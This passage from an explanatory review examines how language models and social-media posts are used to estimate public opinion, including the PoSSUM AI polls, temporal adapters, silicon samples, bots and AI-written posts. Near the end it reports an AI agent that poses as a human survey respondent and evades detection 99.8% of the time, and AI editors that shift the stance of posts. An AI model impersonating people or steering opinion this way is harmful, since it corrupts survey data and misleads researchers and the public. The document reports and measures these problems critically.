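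The model also guessed each user's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and a program used the guesses to reject users whose quota was already full. In one example with a target of 1,500 people, the quota was six for white women aged 45 to 54 who had household incomes of $75,000 to $100,000 and had voted Democratic. Some quotas stayed unfilled, especially for the youngest and oldest adults, and each poll ended with about 1,000 users.

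### From posts to votes

Among users who passed these checks, Cerina collected the latest 20 posts from each user found through the political search and the latest 40 from each user found through a trending topic, because people discussing a topic like football may rarely mention politics. GPT-4o received the posts with the user's name, profile text, location and profile picture. For each trait, it had to write an explanation, choose a category, and rate from 0 to 100 how speculative the choice was. It also predicted how the person would vote if the election took place on the date of their latest post, with staying at home as one option.

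Cerina used four strategies for inferring votes and took the most common answer, to depend less on any one prompt. The simplest strategy listed the same candidates for every user. Another listed only the candidates on the ballot in the user's state. A third added the state's 2020 result. The example prompt for Texas gave this result as shares of the voting-age population, with 31.7% voting for Trump, 28.3% voting for Biden and 39.1% not voting. The fourth strategy inferred the vote together with the user's other traits.

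Cerina then weighted the answers with MRP, using structured priors, which are starting assumptions that neighbouring states resemble each other, as do adjacent age groups and income bands. These priors smooth out some of the differences that a language model exaggerates when it relies on stereotypes.

The 2020 result therefore entered the estimates in several ways. Some of the prompts included it, the quotas and population frame included people's past votes, and the regression used each state's 2020 vote shares.

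### National and state results

The August poll had Trump ahead by 47.2% to 46.4%, and the poll of September 7–12 had Harris ahead by 47.6% to 46.8%. The final poll, of 1,054 users on October 17–26, implied a Harris lead of about 2 points in the national vote, which Trump won by 1.5 points.

The state estimates predicted the winner better. The September poll predicted 301 electoral votes for Trump, who won 312. The final poll correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), missing only Nevada, and gave Trump a 65% chance of victory.

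The predicted margins were much less accurate than the predicted winners. In the final poll, the root mean squared error on the gap between Trump and Harris was 7.3 points, with an average error of 2.6 points towards Harris. The 90% intervals contained only 61% of the results. In the seven swing states, the typical error was about 3 points and six intervals contained the result, though the poll ranked these states in the wrong order.

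Most of the large errors were in safe states, whose estimates MRP had pulled too far towards the national average. After the first two polls, for instance, Trump's estimated lead in West Virginia was 31 points, but he won the state by 42. A sample of 1,000 has on average about 20 people per state, and the first two polls together included only four from Maine.

The polls overestimated support for minor candidates. Pooling all five, Cerina put the average state vote 3.6 points too high for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points too high for Cornel West. Searching for their names may have brought too many of their supporters into the sample. The model had also learned from 2023 polls in which minor candidates looked competitive, and the prompts did not mention that Kennedy had endorsed Trump.

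The first two polls also overestimated turnout, putting it at 70% and 75%, when about 64% of eligible Americans voted. We would expect this from a sample of people who post about politics, although the trending searches were supposed to reduce the problem.

### How impressive is 50 out of 51?

A prediction that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45 of the 51 contests. The six exceptions were Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which Trump won after losing them in 2020.

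A single national swing from the 2020 results was enough to predict those six states correctly. Biden had won them by between 0.2 and 2.8 points, and his next-closest win was Minnesota, by 7.1. Shifting every 2020 margin toward Trump by any amount between 2.8 and 7.1 points therefore gives the right winner in all 51 contests. The final national polling averages had Harris about a point ahead, compared with Biden's 4.5-point win, which implies a swing of about 3.5 points. Applying that swing to the 2020 results would have beaten PoSSUM's score without using any tweets.

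The final PoSSUM poll estimated a swing of 2.5 points. Applying that swing to every state's 2020 margin also gives 50 correct winners out of 51, with the miss in Michigan instead of Nevada. By a rough calculation from the official returns, the typical error in the margins would have been about 3 points, compared with about 5 for the unchanged 2020 margins and 7.3 for PoSSUM.

State results move together because the same events and polling mistakes affect many states at once. If the seven swing states were independent coin tosses, a guesser would get at least six right about 6% of the time. If all seven always went the same way, a guesser who knew this would get all of them right half the time. Real elections fall between these extremes, so 51 correct calls would be far weaker evidence than 51 independent successes. In a more recent case of shared error, final polling averages for the 2026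 midterms underestimated Democrats in several major races and showed the wrong candidate leading for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*).

The September estimates are better evidence for the method. The table gives Trump's lead in points, with negative numbers for a Harris lead. The fourth column is each state's 2020 result plus the 3.7-point national swing in PoSSUM's September poll.

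| State | PoSSUM, first two polls | Polling average at the time | 2020 result plus 3.7 | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.2 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Georgia | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Michigan | 0.0 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Nevada | 1.5 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| North Carolina | 3.9 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 2.4 | −0.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Wisconsin | 4.0 | −2.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Average error | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | |

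PoSSUM's average error was less than half that of the polls, although some voters may have changed their minds after September. But the uniform swing did just as well, so the posts seem to have helped with the national figure but not with the differences between these states. Even that help may have been luck, because the true swing was 5.9 points and PoSSUM's estimate of it got worse as the election approached.

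### Comparison with other pollsters

Cerina compared the final poll with 464 state polls from 137 pollsters, using each pollster's latest poll in each state since July 25. In the states it had in common with each pollster, PoSSUM's typical error was 3.3 points lower than CNN/SSRS's, 1.1 lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than that of the *New York Times* and Siena College. It was 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. Overall, PoSSUM did about as well as the average pollster.

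That is a respectable result for a poll that interviewed no one, but the comparison with other polls isn't quite fair. Some of them may have been weeks older. Random sampling alone also gives a state poll of 800 people a standard error of about 3.5 points on the margin, while PoSSUM's state estimates avoided much of this noise by relying heavily on the 2020 results.

PoSSUM's main advantage over the highest-rated pollsters was that it leaned less towards Harris, which helped in 2024 because most polls underestimated Trump. The same difference would have hurt in November 2026, when the polls underestimated Democrats. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that late polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, which they were on track to win by about 14.

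### Novel learning, human alignment and time sensitivity

An anonymous reviewer of a related paper had objected that polling means learning from people now, which the model did not do. Cerina turned the objection into three conditions for a credible AI poll. The poll must contain information beyond what went into it (novel learning), its answers must match those of humans (human alignment), and it must pick up real changes in opinion over time (time sensitivity).

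He tested novel learning by checking whether the final poll captured how groups had moved since 2020. The table shows the change in Trump's margin, in points. The benchmark for the national figure is the actual result. No official results exist by age or ethnicity, so the benchmark for each group is an average of other polls. YouGov's benchmark differs slightly because it leaves out YouGov's own polls.

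| Group | PoSSUM | Benchmark | YouGov | Benchmark for YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| White | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Aged 18–25 | 1.9 | 21.4 | 13.6 | 23.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 4.4 | 10.3 | −1.4 | 13.3 |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.0 | −3.0 | 5.2 | −5.3 |

Cerina considers this strong evidence of novel learning, partly because PoSSUM got the direction of change right for every group except people aged 65 or older. But all the other groups had moved towards Trump, so predicting that every group would do so would have scored the same.

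The sizes of the changes are more informative. Across the ten groups reported for both pollsters, PoSSUM missed its benchmarks by 5.3 points on average and YouGov by about 6. Assuming every group moved by PoSSUM's national figure of 2.5 points would have given an average miss of 6.2. The posts therefore seem to have improved slightly on that assumption, mostly because the estimate for Black voters was accurate.

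PoSSUM almost completely missed the large shift among Hispanic voters. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, because it treated Republican support as evidence that a user was not from a minority. If so, the users it labelled as Hispanic would have been disproportionately Democratic, and weighting by ethnicity would not have corrected this. The error for young people looks even larger, but part of it comes from comparing mismatched age groups.

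To test human alignment, Cerina calculated the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if PoSSUM's estimates and their uncertainty were right. This probability was 8.7% for the national change, 0.4% for Hispanic voters and close to zero for college graduates. For most other groups it was above 10%, which he takes as moderate evidence of alignment.

A less precise poll can pass this test more easily. PoSSUM missed the national change by 3.3 points and YouGov by 4.0, yet YouGov's probability was close to zero because its larger samples gave it much narrower intervals. Cerina's conclusion that PoSSUM was closer to real people than YouGov therefore doesn't follow from the test. PoSSUM's state intervals also contained the true result too rarely, which is further evidence against alignment.

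None of this shows whether GPT-4o correctly inferred any particular user's vote. Cerina recommends checking that with linked data.

Time sensitivity was the weakest of the three. Cerina estimated the probability that PoSSUM's five polls rose and fell with the polling average. It was 18% for the national figure and above 50% for only three of the 13 groups. YouGov did little better, with probabilities above 50% for four of its ten groups. Five polls of 1,000 people are too few to detect changes of a point or two, so Cerina rightly calls this test inconclusive.

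### What came from the posts and what came from the model

For 2,814 of the 4,982 users, GPT-4o rated its guess for at least one trait needed for the estimates as highly speculative (above 80 out of 100). When Cerina dropped these users, the state estimates became considerably less accurate. The smaller sample caused some of this loss, but he argues that the guesses also contained useful information. They may reflect, for example, how people with a certain job or writing style tend to vote.

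That helps if the aim is an accurate estimate, but it makes the method harder to trust as a measure of current opinion. When a user's posts contain no clue, the model relies on what it learned before October 2023. Cerina acknowledges that a model given only demographic profiles might have done just as well. To find out, he would have needed to run the same model on the same sample with and without the posts.

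### When the model declines

OpenAI released newer versions of GPT-4o during the campaign, but they classified some inputs as high-risk and too often refused to infer users' traits. Cerina therefore used the May version for all five polls.

Refusals are a new form of nonresponse. If a model declines more often for users whose posts mention religion or ethnicity, the sample will include too few of these users, and their opinions may differ from those of others in the same quota.

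In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), many models also refused a simpler request to predict the winner. The researchers instead asked the models how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions, and worked out the result those answers implied.

### AI polls in the 2026 midterms

Duch and Cerina also worked on an AI poll of the November 2026 midterms that used invented people instead of X users. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave each invented person a biography and memories of major events, and showed some of them news before asking how they would vote. The poll showed a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the House vote, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

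Jonaitis and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of leftward bias. But Democrats were on track to win by about 14 points, so the researchers' estimate of the margin was roughly 5 points too high and the late polls were roughly 5 points too low. These errors come from a single weekly wave, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

A test in 14 Senate races went worse. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* had GPT-6 Sol answer for 1,000 invented voters per state, five weeks before the election. The forecasts picked the right winner in nine races, with a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin. Polling averages from the same day picked ten winners, with a typical error of 6.4 points. Both leaned too far towards Republicans, the AI forecasts by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it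 has a commercial interest in this result, but it finalised its forecasts before the vote.

The invented voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A model can infer little about these people from their age and past vote, so recent posts might help most for them, if they post about politics.

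## Asking a model trained on online text what the public thinks

In the PoSSUM polls, GPT-4o read one user's posts at a time, and Cerina then weighted and aggregated the results. Researchers can also leave the aggregation to the model. They ask a survey question of a model trained on text that includes many posts, and treat its answer as an estimate for a whole group.

A researcher can ask a general model, such as GPT-4o, what percentage of Americans would choose each answer to a survey question. The model's training text includes posts, but also news, books and published polls, in proportions that developers usually keep secret. Alternatively, the researcher can first train a model further on a chosen set of posts, such as those from one week or from one party's supporters. The researcher then knows who wrote the extra text and when. If two copies of a model differ only in their extra text,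 a consistent difference between their answers must come from that text.

### One adapter for each week of tweets

In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) used the second approach to follow the mood of Britain from November 2019 to June 2020, which included the first COVID-19 lockdown. They collected the tweets, retweets and replies of 21,576 British users, leaving out organisations and accounts with very high or very low activity. This gave them about 385,000 tweets a week for 35 weeks.

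They then trained a separate adapter for each week. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers added to a model while its original numbers stay fixed. The model was Llama 3 8B, and each adapter had less than 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would change. Training, which used no survey data, adjusted the adapter so that the model gave a higher probability to each next word in that week's tweets. If unusually many people wrote that week that they were frightened, the model became slightly more likely to finish similar sentences with "scared".

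For each week, the researchers switched on that week's adapter and entered a question from YouGov's weekly survey of about 2,000 British adults, which asks how people have felt in the past week. After the question they added "I felt" and one of the answer options, such as "scared", and recorded the probability the model gave to that option, without having it generate any text. They repeated this for every option to produce a weekly series for each emotion, which they averaged over three training runs and smoothed over three weeks.

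The levels of these probabilities depend mostly on Llama 3's original training, so they can't be read as percentages of people. If "scared" rises from 0.010 to 0.015 while "sad" stays at 0.020, this suggests that fear increased, but not that 1.5% of Britons were scared or that more of them were sad than scared. Ahnert and colleagues therefore rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and compared only its rises and falls with the survey.

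The series for "scared", "happy", "sad", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic" correlated strongly and positively with YouGov's results. Fear peaked in both sources when the government announced the lockdown. Several other emotions were only weakly related to the survey, and "optimistic" had a strong negative correlation, so the model's figure tended to fall when YouGov found Britons more optimistic.

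The problem with "optimistic" seems to come from the tweets rather than the adapters. The researchers also ran a conventional classifier, trained on hand-labelled tweets, on the same data, and its count of optimistic tweets also moved in the opposite direction to the survey. Both methods showed a second rise in fear around June 1 that YouGov did not find. The classifier covered only four of the survey's emotions, but on those it matched the survey slightly better than the adapters did.

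Adapters let researchers ask new questions without labelling any tweets. The estimates of disapproval of the government correlated strongly with YouGov's figures. The correlations were moderate for views of Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and of the National Health Service, with only nine monthly surveys to compare.

Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether the answers depended on the tweets. They took tweets that people had already labelled happy or sad and trained adapters on 11 mixtures, from all happy to all sad. The probability of "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, although single training runs varied a lot. This is good evidence that an adapter can learn the balance of feeling in a body of text.

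The match with the survey is less convincing. The 35 weeks contain one enormous shock, which almost any measure of fear should detect. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the weeks, which removes the slow drift of real moods, so the test makes it too easy for two drifting series to look related. They also favoured light training partly because heavier training matched the survey less well. Without the survey, nobody would have known that the figures for optimism tended to fall when optimism rose.

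### Partisan tweets and news audiences

In the earlier *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained models on text from different groups instead of different weeks. They classified American Twitter users as Democrats or Republicans based on the politicians those users followed, and fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 4.8 million tweets from each side. Each copy then completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. The researchers used the average scores to predict which party's supporters would rate each of 30 people and groups more warmly in an American National Election Studies survey.

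The best version got 97.3% of the items right, or about 29 out of 30. The researchers also analyzed the same tweets directly, by searching for each name (surnames for people) and averaging the sentiment of the tweets they found. This got 28 out of 30 right. The fine-tuned models beat it by about one item at best, and only with two of the four prompt phrasings. When the prompt was just the name, their accuracy fell to 84.7%.

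The gap may be small partly because the models were mostly repeating tweets. In a check of their output, 65% of the Republican model's sentences and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training data, ignoring capitals. The task was also fairly easy, since Democrats gave the warmer rating to 70% of the items, and it tested only which party was warmer, not by how much.

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained models on what people read or watched instead of what they wrote. They adapted BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to a week of coronavirus stories from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio). They had the model fill in the blank in sentences like "The coronavirus outbreak is a [blank] threat", and compared the probabilities of "major" and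 "minor" with the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

The correlation was 0.46, a real improvement over the 0.27 for BERT without the news stories. But a regression that used these scores, demographics and attention to the news to predict the share of people giving each answer still had an error of about 22 percentage points.

The method did worse on consumer confidence, with a correlation of only 0.10 across all questions. The correlation was 0.38 on questions about how the country had been doing and negative on questions about how the respondent's own finances had changed. This makes sense because people learn about the national economy from the news but know about their own finances from experience.

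### Asking a general model for the result

Researchers can ask a general model either for the whole distribution of answers or for one invented person's answer at a time. Gong and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, they either asked the model for the percentage choosing each option or had it answer 20 times as a member of the group.

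Asking for percentages was more accurate than using invented people in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.09 for percentages and about 0.2 for invented people. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.09 would be a gap of about 9 percentage points.

The invented people did badly because they agreed with one another too much. Suppose that 60% of moderate white women support a policy. If the model gives the most likely answer every time, all 20 invented women support it, and the estimate is 100%. In many cases, all 20 answers were in fact identical. *Inferring the Public Mind*, which compared several models with polls by Pew, likewise found that asking about the public as a whole was consistently more accurate than averaging the answers of invented people. GPT-4's error on four recent polls was between 4% and 9%. Its answers matched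 Democrats' views better than Republicans', though this bias was weaker in later models.

Gong and colleagues also found larger errors for conservatives, but they measured only the size of each error, not its direction, so their results don't show whether the model made conservatives look too liberal.

Silicon samples are also sensitive to details of the prompt that should not matter. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 real survey respondents and asked for their views on 30 policies. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the order of the facts in each profile. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. This range overstates the usual effect of order, since the standard deviation was 4 points and some of the variation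 may be random. But a researcher who tried several orders and reported one could still change the result substantially.

Models made larger errors when estimating opinion about a candidate during a campaign. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used near-daily answers that an earlier study had collected from models during the 2024 US election. The models had to estimate the percentages of voters who would rate Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably or unfavourably in an exit poll. The researchers compared these estimates with five ordinary polls from July to October.

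All nine model versions in the Harris comparison overestimated the share of people who viewed her favourably. The middle estimate was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged more than 80%. Giving models web search did not reliably improve their estimates, although the polls were online. Some models refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused questions about Harris but not about Trump.

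The models mostly agreed with one another about Trump, but the polls differed from one another. The estimates were typically 5 to 8 points below the polls by Gallup and Quinnipiac University, and as much as 10 to 15 points above one by ABC News and Ipsos. These figures imply that the Quinnipiac and ABC polls were at least 15 points apart, though both interviewed people on the same five days in August. The gap is probably partly because Quinnipiac's figure was for likely voters and ABC's was for all adults, but the error for Harris is too large to explain this way.

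The models also hardly tracked changes over time. Many gave the same figure for days, and GPT-4o's estimate for Trump never changed. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training text contained a decade of material about Trump's popularity but much less about Harris's, and that it may have overrepresented some online communities. These models are all old now, so the size of the Harris error is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

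### Polls that social-media users run themselves

*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested 15 models on polls that users had posted on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. The collection has 1,959 original polls, or 3,918 counting machine-translated copies. The models received each poll's question and options, along with notes on the platform, the topic and recent events, and predicted how the votes had split. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls further when a model puts votes on an option far from the right one.

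| Model | Score | Named the most popular option |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.892 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.880 | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned on surveys | 0.805 | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 36.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned on surveys | 0.774 | 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on surveys | 0.782 | 37.0% |
| Same share for every option | 0.701 | 30.7% |

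The three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on survey results scored lower than the ordinary versions. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys makes models worse at understanding opinion on social media. That may be right, but the gap could also come from a difference in instruction training. The task came with long instructions, and the ordinary versions had been trained to follow instructions, while the survey-tuned ones started from versions that hadn't. The two smaller survey-tuned models were also slightly better than the ordinary versions at naming the most popular option.

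Removing the notes lowered scores by about 6% on average. However, some notes nearly revealed the answer. For example, a Reddit poll asking how threatened people felt by AI replacing their jobs came with a note that layoffs caused by AI were increasing job insecurity.

A high score on this test would not show that a model can estimate public opinion accurately. The job poll had 6,567 votes, more than most national polls, but they came from people who saw it on Reddit and chose to vote. The researchers' notes describe Reddit's users as generally tech-oriented. The researchers also removed polls with hostile language, which probably excluded some heated political subjects. Tuning a model on representative surveys could therefore improve its estimates of national opinion while making it worse at predicting Reddit polls.

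### Remembered polls, stereotypes or absorbed posts

A general model could match a poll's result because its training text included that result, or an older poll with the same question. It could also work out the result from what it has learned about groups, for example that most Republicans oppose a policy and roughly how many Republicans there are. Or it could have learned the opinions expressed in millions of posts, and only then would it be measuring opinion from digital traces.

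Researchers can test whether a model is recalling published poll results by using polls conducted after its training ended. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses 250 questions from polls conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, by nine pollsters in nine countries. The models answer without web search, so they can't be recalling those results. But pollsters often ask the same question for years, so a model could do well by repeating a result from 2024. A stricter test would use new questions, or ones on which opinion had recently changed, and check whether the model was more accurate than the last poll published before its training ended.

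Models trained on text from a particular period can also pick up poll results. BERT's original training text, from Wikipedia and books, predated the pandemic and so could not have contained surveys about COVID-19, but the news stories that Chu and colleagues added could include them. One of the Fox News sentences closest in meaning to their question about the threat from the virus reported a new poll in which about 3 in 10 Americans were not worried at all. Jiang and colleagues avoided later text by ending their collection of tweets on the day their survey began, but those tweets could still have included results from earlier polls.

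A model's stereotypes are easier to detect in its estimates for groups than in its estimates for the whole sample. Shor and colleagues had models answer 30 policy questions as each of more than 17,000 survey respondents. Gemini 3 Flash's median error was 6.7 percentage points for the whole sample, but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. The error was smaller for the whole sample presumably because the model exaggerated the differences between the parties, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Across models, answers depended heavily on the respondent's party and much less on anything else in their profile. A model that had learned what people actually write should do better on people who disagree with their party.

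To show that a model has absorbed opinion from posts, researchers have to change the posts it is trained on and see whether its answers change. Ahnert and colleagues did this with their mixtures of happy and sad tweets. Outside researchers can't do it with GPT-4o, because they would have to remove the posts from its training text and train it again. The accuracy of general models on polls is therefore weak evidence that they have absorbed opinion from social media.

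Researchers could train an adapter for an open-weight model on posts written after the model's original training ended, then ask the model about an issue on which opinion had since changed. If the adapter brought the answer closer to a new poll, the posts would be the likely reason, provided that none of them quoted the poll. Researchers should also compare the adapter with the simpler method of labeling and counting the same posts, which the adapter in the British study did not beat.

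## How bots, AI-written posts and platform rules change the data

The methods described so far assume that a person wrote each post. That assumption is becoming less reliable, and platforms keep changing which posts they show, which they delete and who may collect them.

### Automated accounts

Automated accounts, or bots, distort a count in whichever direction their owners want. Suppose 1,000 residents, evenly split over a congestion charge, each post about it twice. Opponents then set up 50 bots that post 40 times each. Measured support falls from 50% to 48% if the researcher counts accounts, and to 25% if they count posts. The number of posts also doubles, so residents seem to care about the charge more than they do.

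Counting bots requires a reliable detector. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a new one, cites an older estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots. Bots that run on language models vary their wording and habits, which has made older detectors noticeably less accurate. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that published accuracy scores are too high because the tests compare bots with randomly chosen users instead of people who post as often as bots do. Detectors also often fail on later data because bots change.

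A poor bot filter can distort measured opinion more than the bots do. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the real people. The filter then removes 800 bots and 900 people. If most of those people are keen campaigners, it lowers measured support for whichever side has more of these campaigners.

Bots also affect data on what people read and search for. According to Fortune (2026), the internet company Cloudflare found in late August that bots made 61.9% of search requests. Raw counts of searches or page views can therefore overstate public interest in a subject, and it is hard to tell from them which side people are on.

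### How much of the text AI writes

In July 2026, the AI-detection company Pangram published figures on posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past. PPC Land reports that the sample contained 1,002,627 posts, collected from users who had agreed to share their data. The table shows the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated from April to June, as reported by The Decoder.

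| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures describe what people who installed an AI detector saw, which depends on whom they follow and how each platform selects posts. Pangram also left out everything shorter than 50 words, because detectors need more text than that. This cutoff would exclude the resident's 18-word complaint about traffic and a large share of political posts on X.

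Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, provide a rare check on how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. They ran EditLens, an open-weight detector that Pangram helped develop, on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it put 23.2% of them in its top class, "AI-generated". It also put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release in that class, although people had almost certainly written them. Correcting for these errors with the misclassification formula gives a true share of about 18% if the detector catches every AI-written post, and about 23% if it catches 80% of them. Both estimates assume that the detector mislabels recent human writing as often as it mislabeled the earlier posts.

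Political posts may contain less AI text than others. The fifth of LinkedIn authors who relied most on AI wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who relied on it least. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The monthly share identified as machine-generated never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics but reached 8.46% in r/teenagers. These are low estimates because the detection threshold was very strict, and they are now old.

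AI can distort an opinion total by changing how much each person counts. A high share of AI-written posts doesn't by itself make the total wrong, because someone who asks a chatbot to write a post in favour of the charge probably does favour it. But the heaviest AI users on LinkedIn averaged 5.3 posts in the nine months, compared with 3.9 for the lightest, so a count of posts gives each of them about 36% more weight. Wu and colleagues also found that an author's AI-assisted posts received slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. Totals weighted by posts or reactions therefore lean towards the opinions of people who write with AI.

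### When an AI edit changes the stance

An AI edit can also change the opinion in the post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The researchers instructed the models to either improve an existing post or draft one from a short argument, while preserving the original voice and meaning. They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers that compared it with human-written texts on both sides.

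All nine models shifted the scores in consistent directions. For example, one version of Google's Gemma moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so the biases would not necessarily cancel out if users chose different models. The biases correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' answers to direct political questions, and on atheism the two went in opposite directions, so a researcher can't predict the effect of editing from those answers.

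The main analysis left out edited posts that had switched sides, on the assumption that users would notice and reject them. The remaining edits made a post's stance stronger or weaker, which can still change a count of labels. Suppose that 40 posts clearly support a policy, 40 clearly oppose it and 20 mildly favour it, and that a model labels the mild posts neutral. Support is then 50% among posts that take a side. If users run these posts through an AI editor, 10 of the mild posts might become clear support and 10 of the opposing posts might become mild enough to count as neutral. Measured support would rise to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. If people adopt the editor gradually, measured support will rise gradually too and look like a trend in opinion.

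The classifiers may have reacted partly to polished wording, since they learned from unpolished human posts. This would still be a problem for measurement, because a researcher's classifier trained on older posts could make the same mistake.

Edits might also change real opinions, if people respond to what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by having each person repeatedly average their original opinion with the edited opinions of people they follow. Let λ be the weight on the person's original opinion, and let *m* be the share of a post's opinion that survives editing, with the rest coming from a fixed position built into the AI. If everyone uses the editor, everyone has the same λ and friends influence each other equally, then

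shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × average bias of a single edit

With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.8, the long-run shift is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6 times the bias of a single edit. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large. These results come from a model of society, and nobody has observed the effect on a platform. If it did happen, both posts and poll results would shift, whereas a change in wording alone would shift only the posts.

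Platforms control some of these biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which has the chatbot Grok add context to a post. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed an instruction that included "challenging mainstream narratives". LinkedIn dropped its own tool for improving posts after more than two years, so any time series of LinkedIn posts could show a break at that point.

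### AI respondents in online polls

Polls that recruit online have a similar problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described an AI agent that poses as a person to fill in surveys. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that tracks devices and past behaviour. One co-author of the reply works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

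Two attempts to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys gave different results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their tests to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses but in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Two of the second paper's authors work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

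The studies' different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed any of the five tests, which could include a person who pasted in an answer, while the ten-platform study looked mainly for fully automated respondents. Both found Mechanical Turk by far the worst platform. This also matters for research on posts, because researchers have often judged language models against "human" labels from Mechanical Turk workers.

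Fake respondents bias some estimates more than others. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that bogus respondents, human or automated, tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. If 2% of real respondents hold a rare opinion and 5% of the sample is bogus and always says yes, the poll will estimate that 6.9% of people hold it. Bogus respondents also often claim to be young or Hispanic, and in a 2023 test the errors for those groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population.

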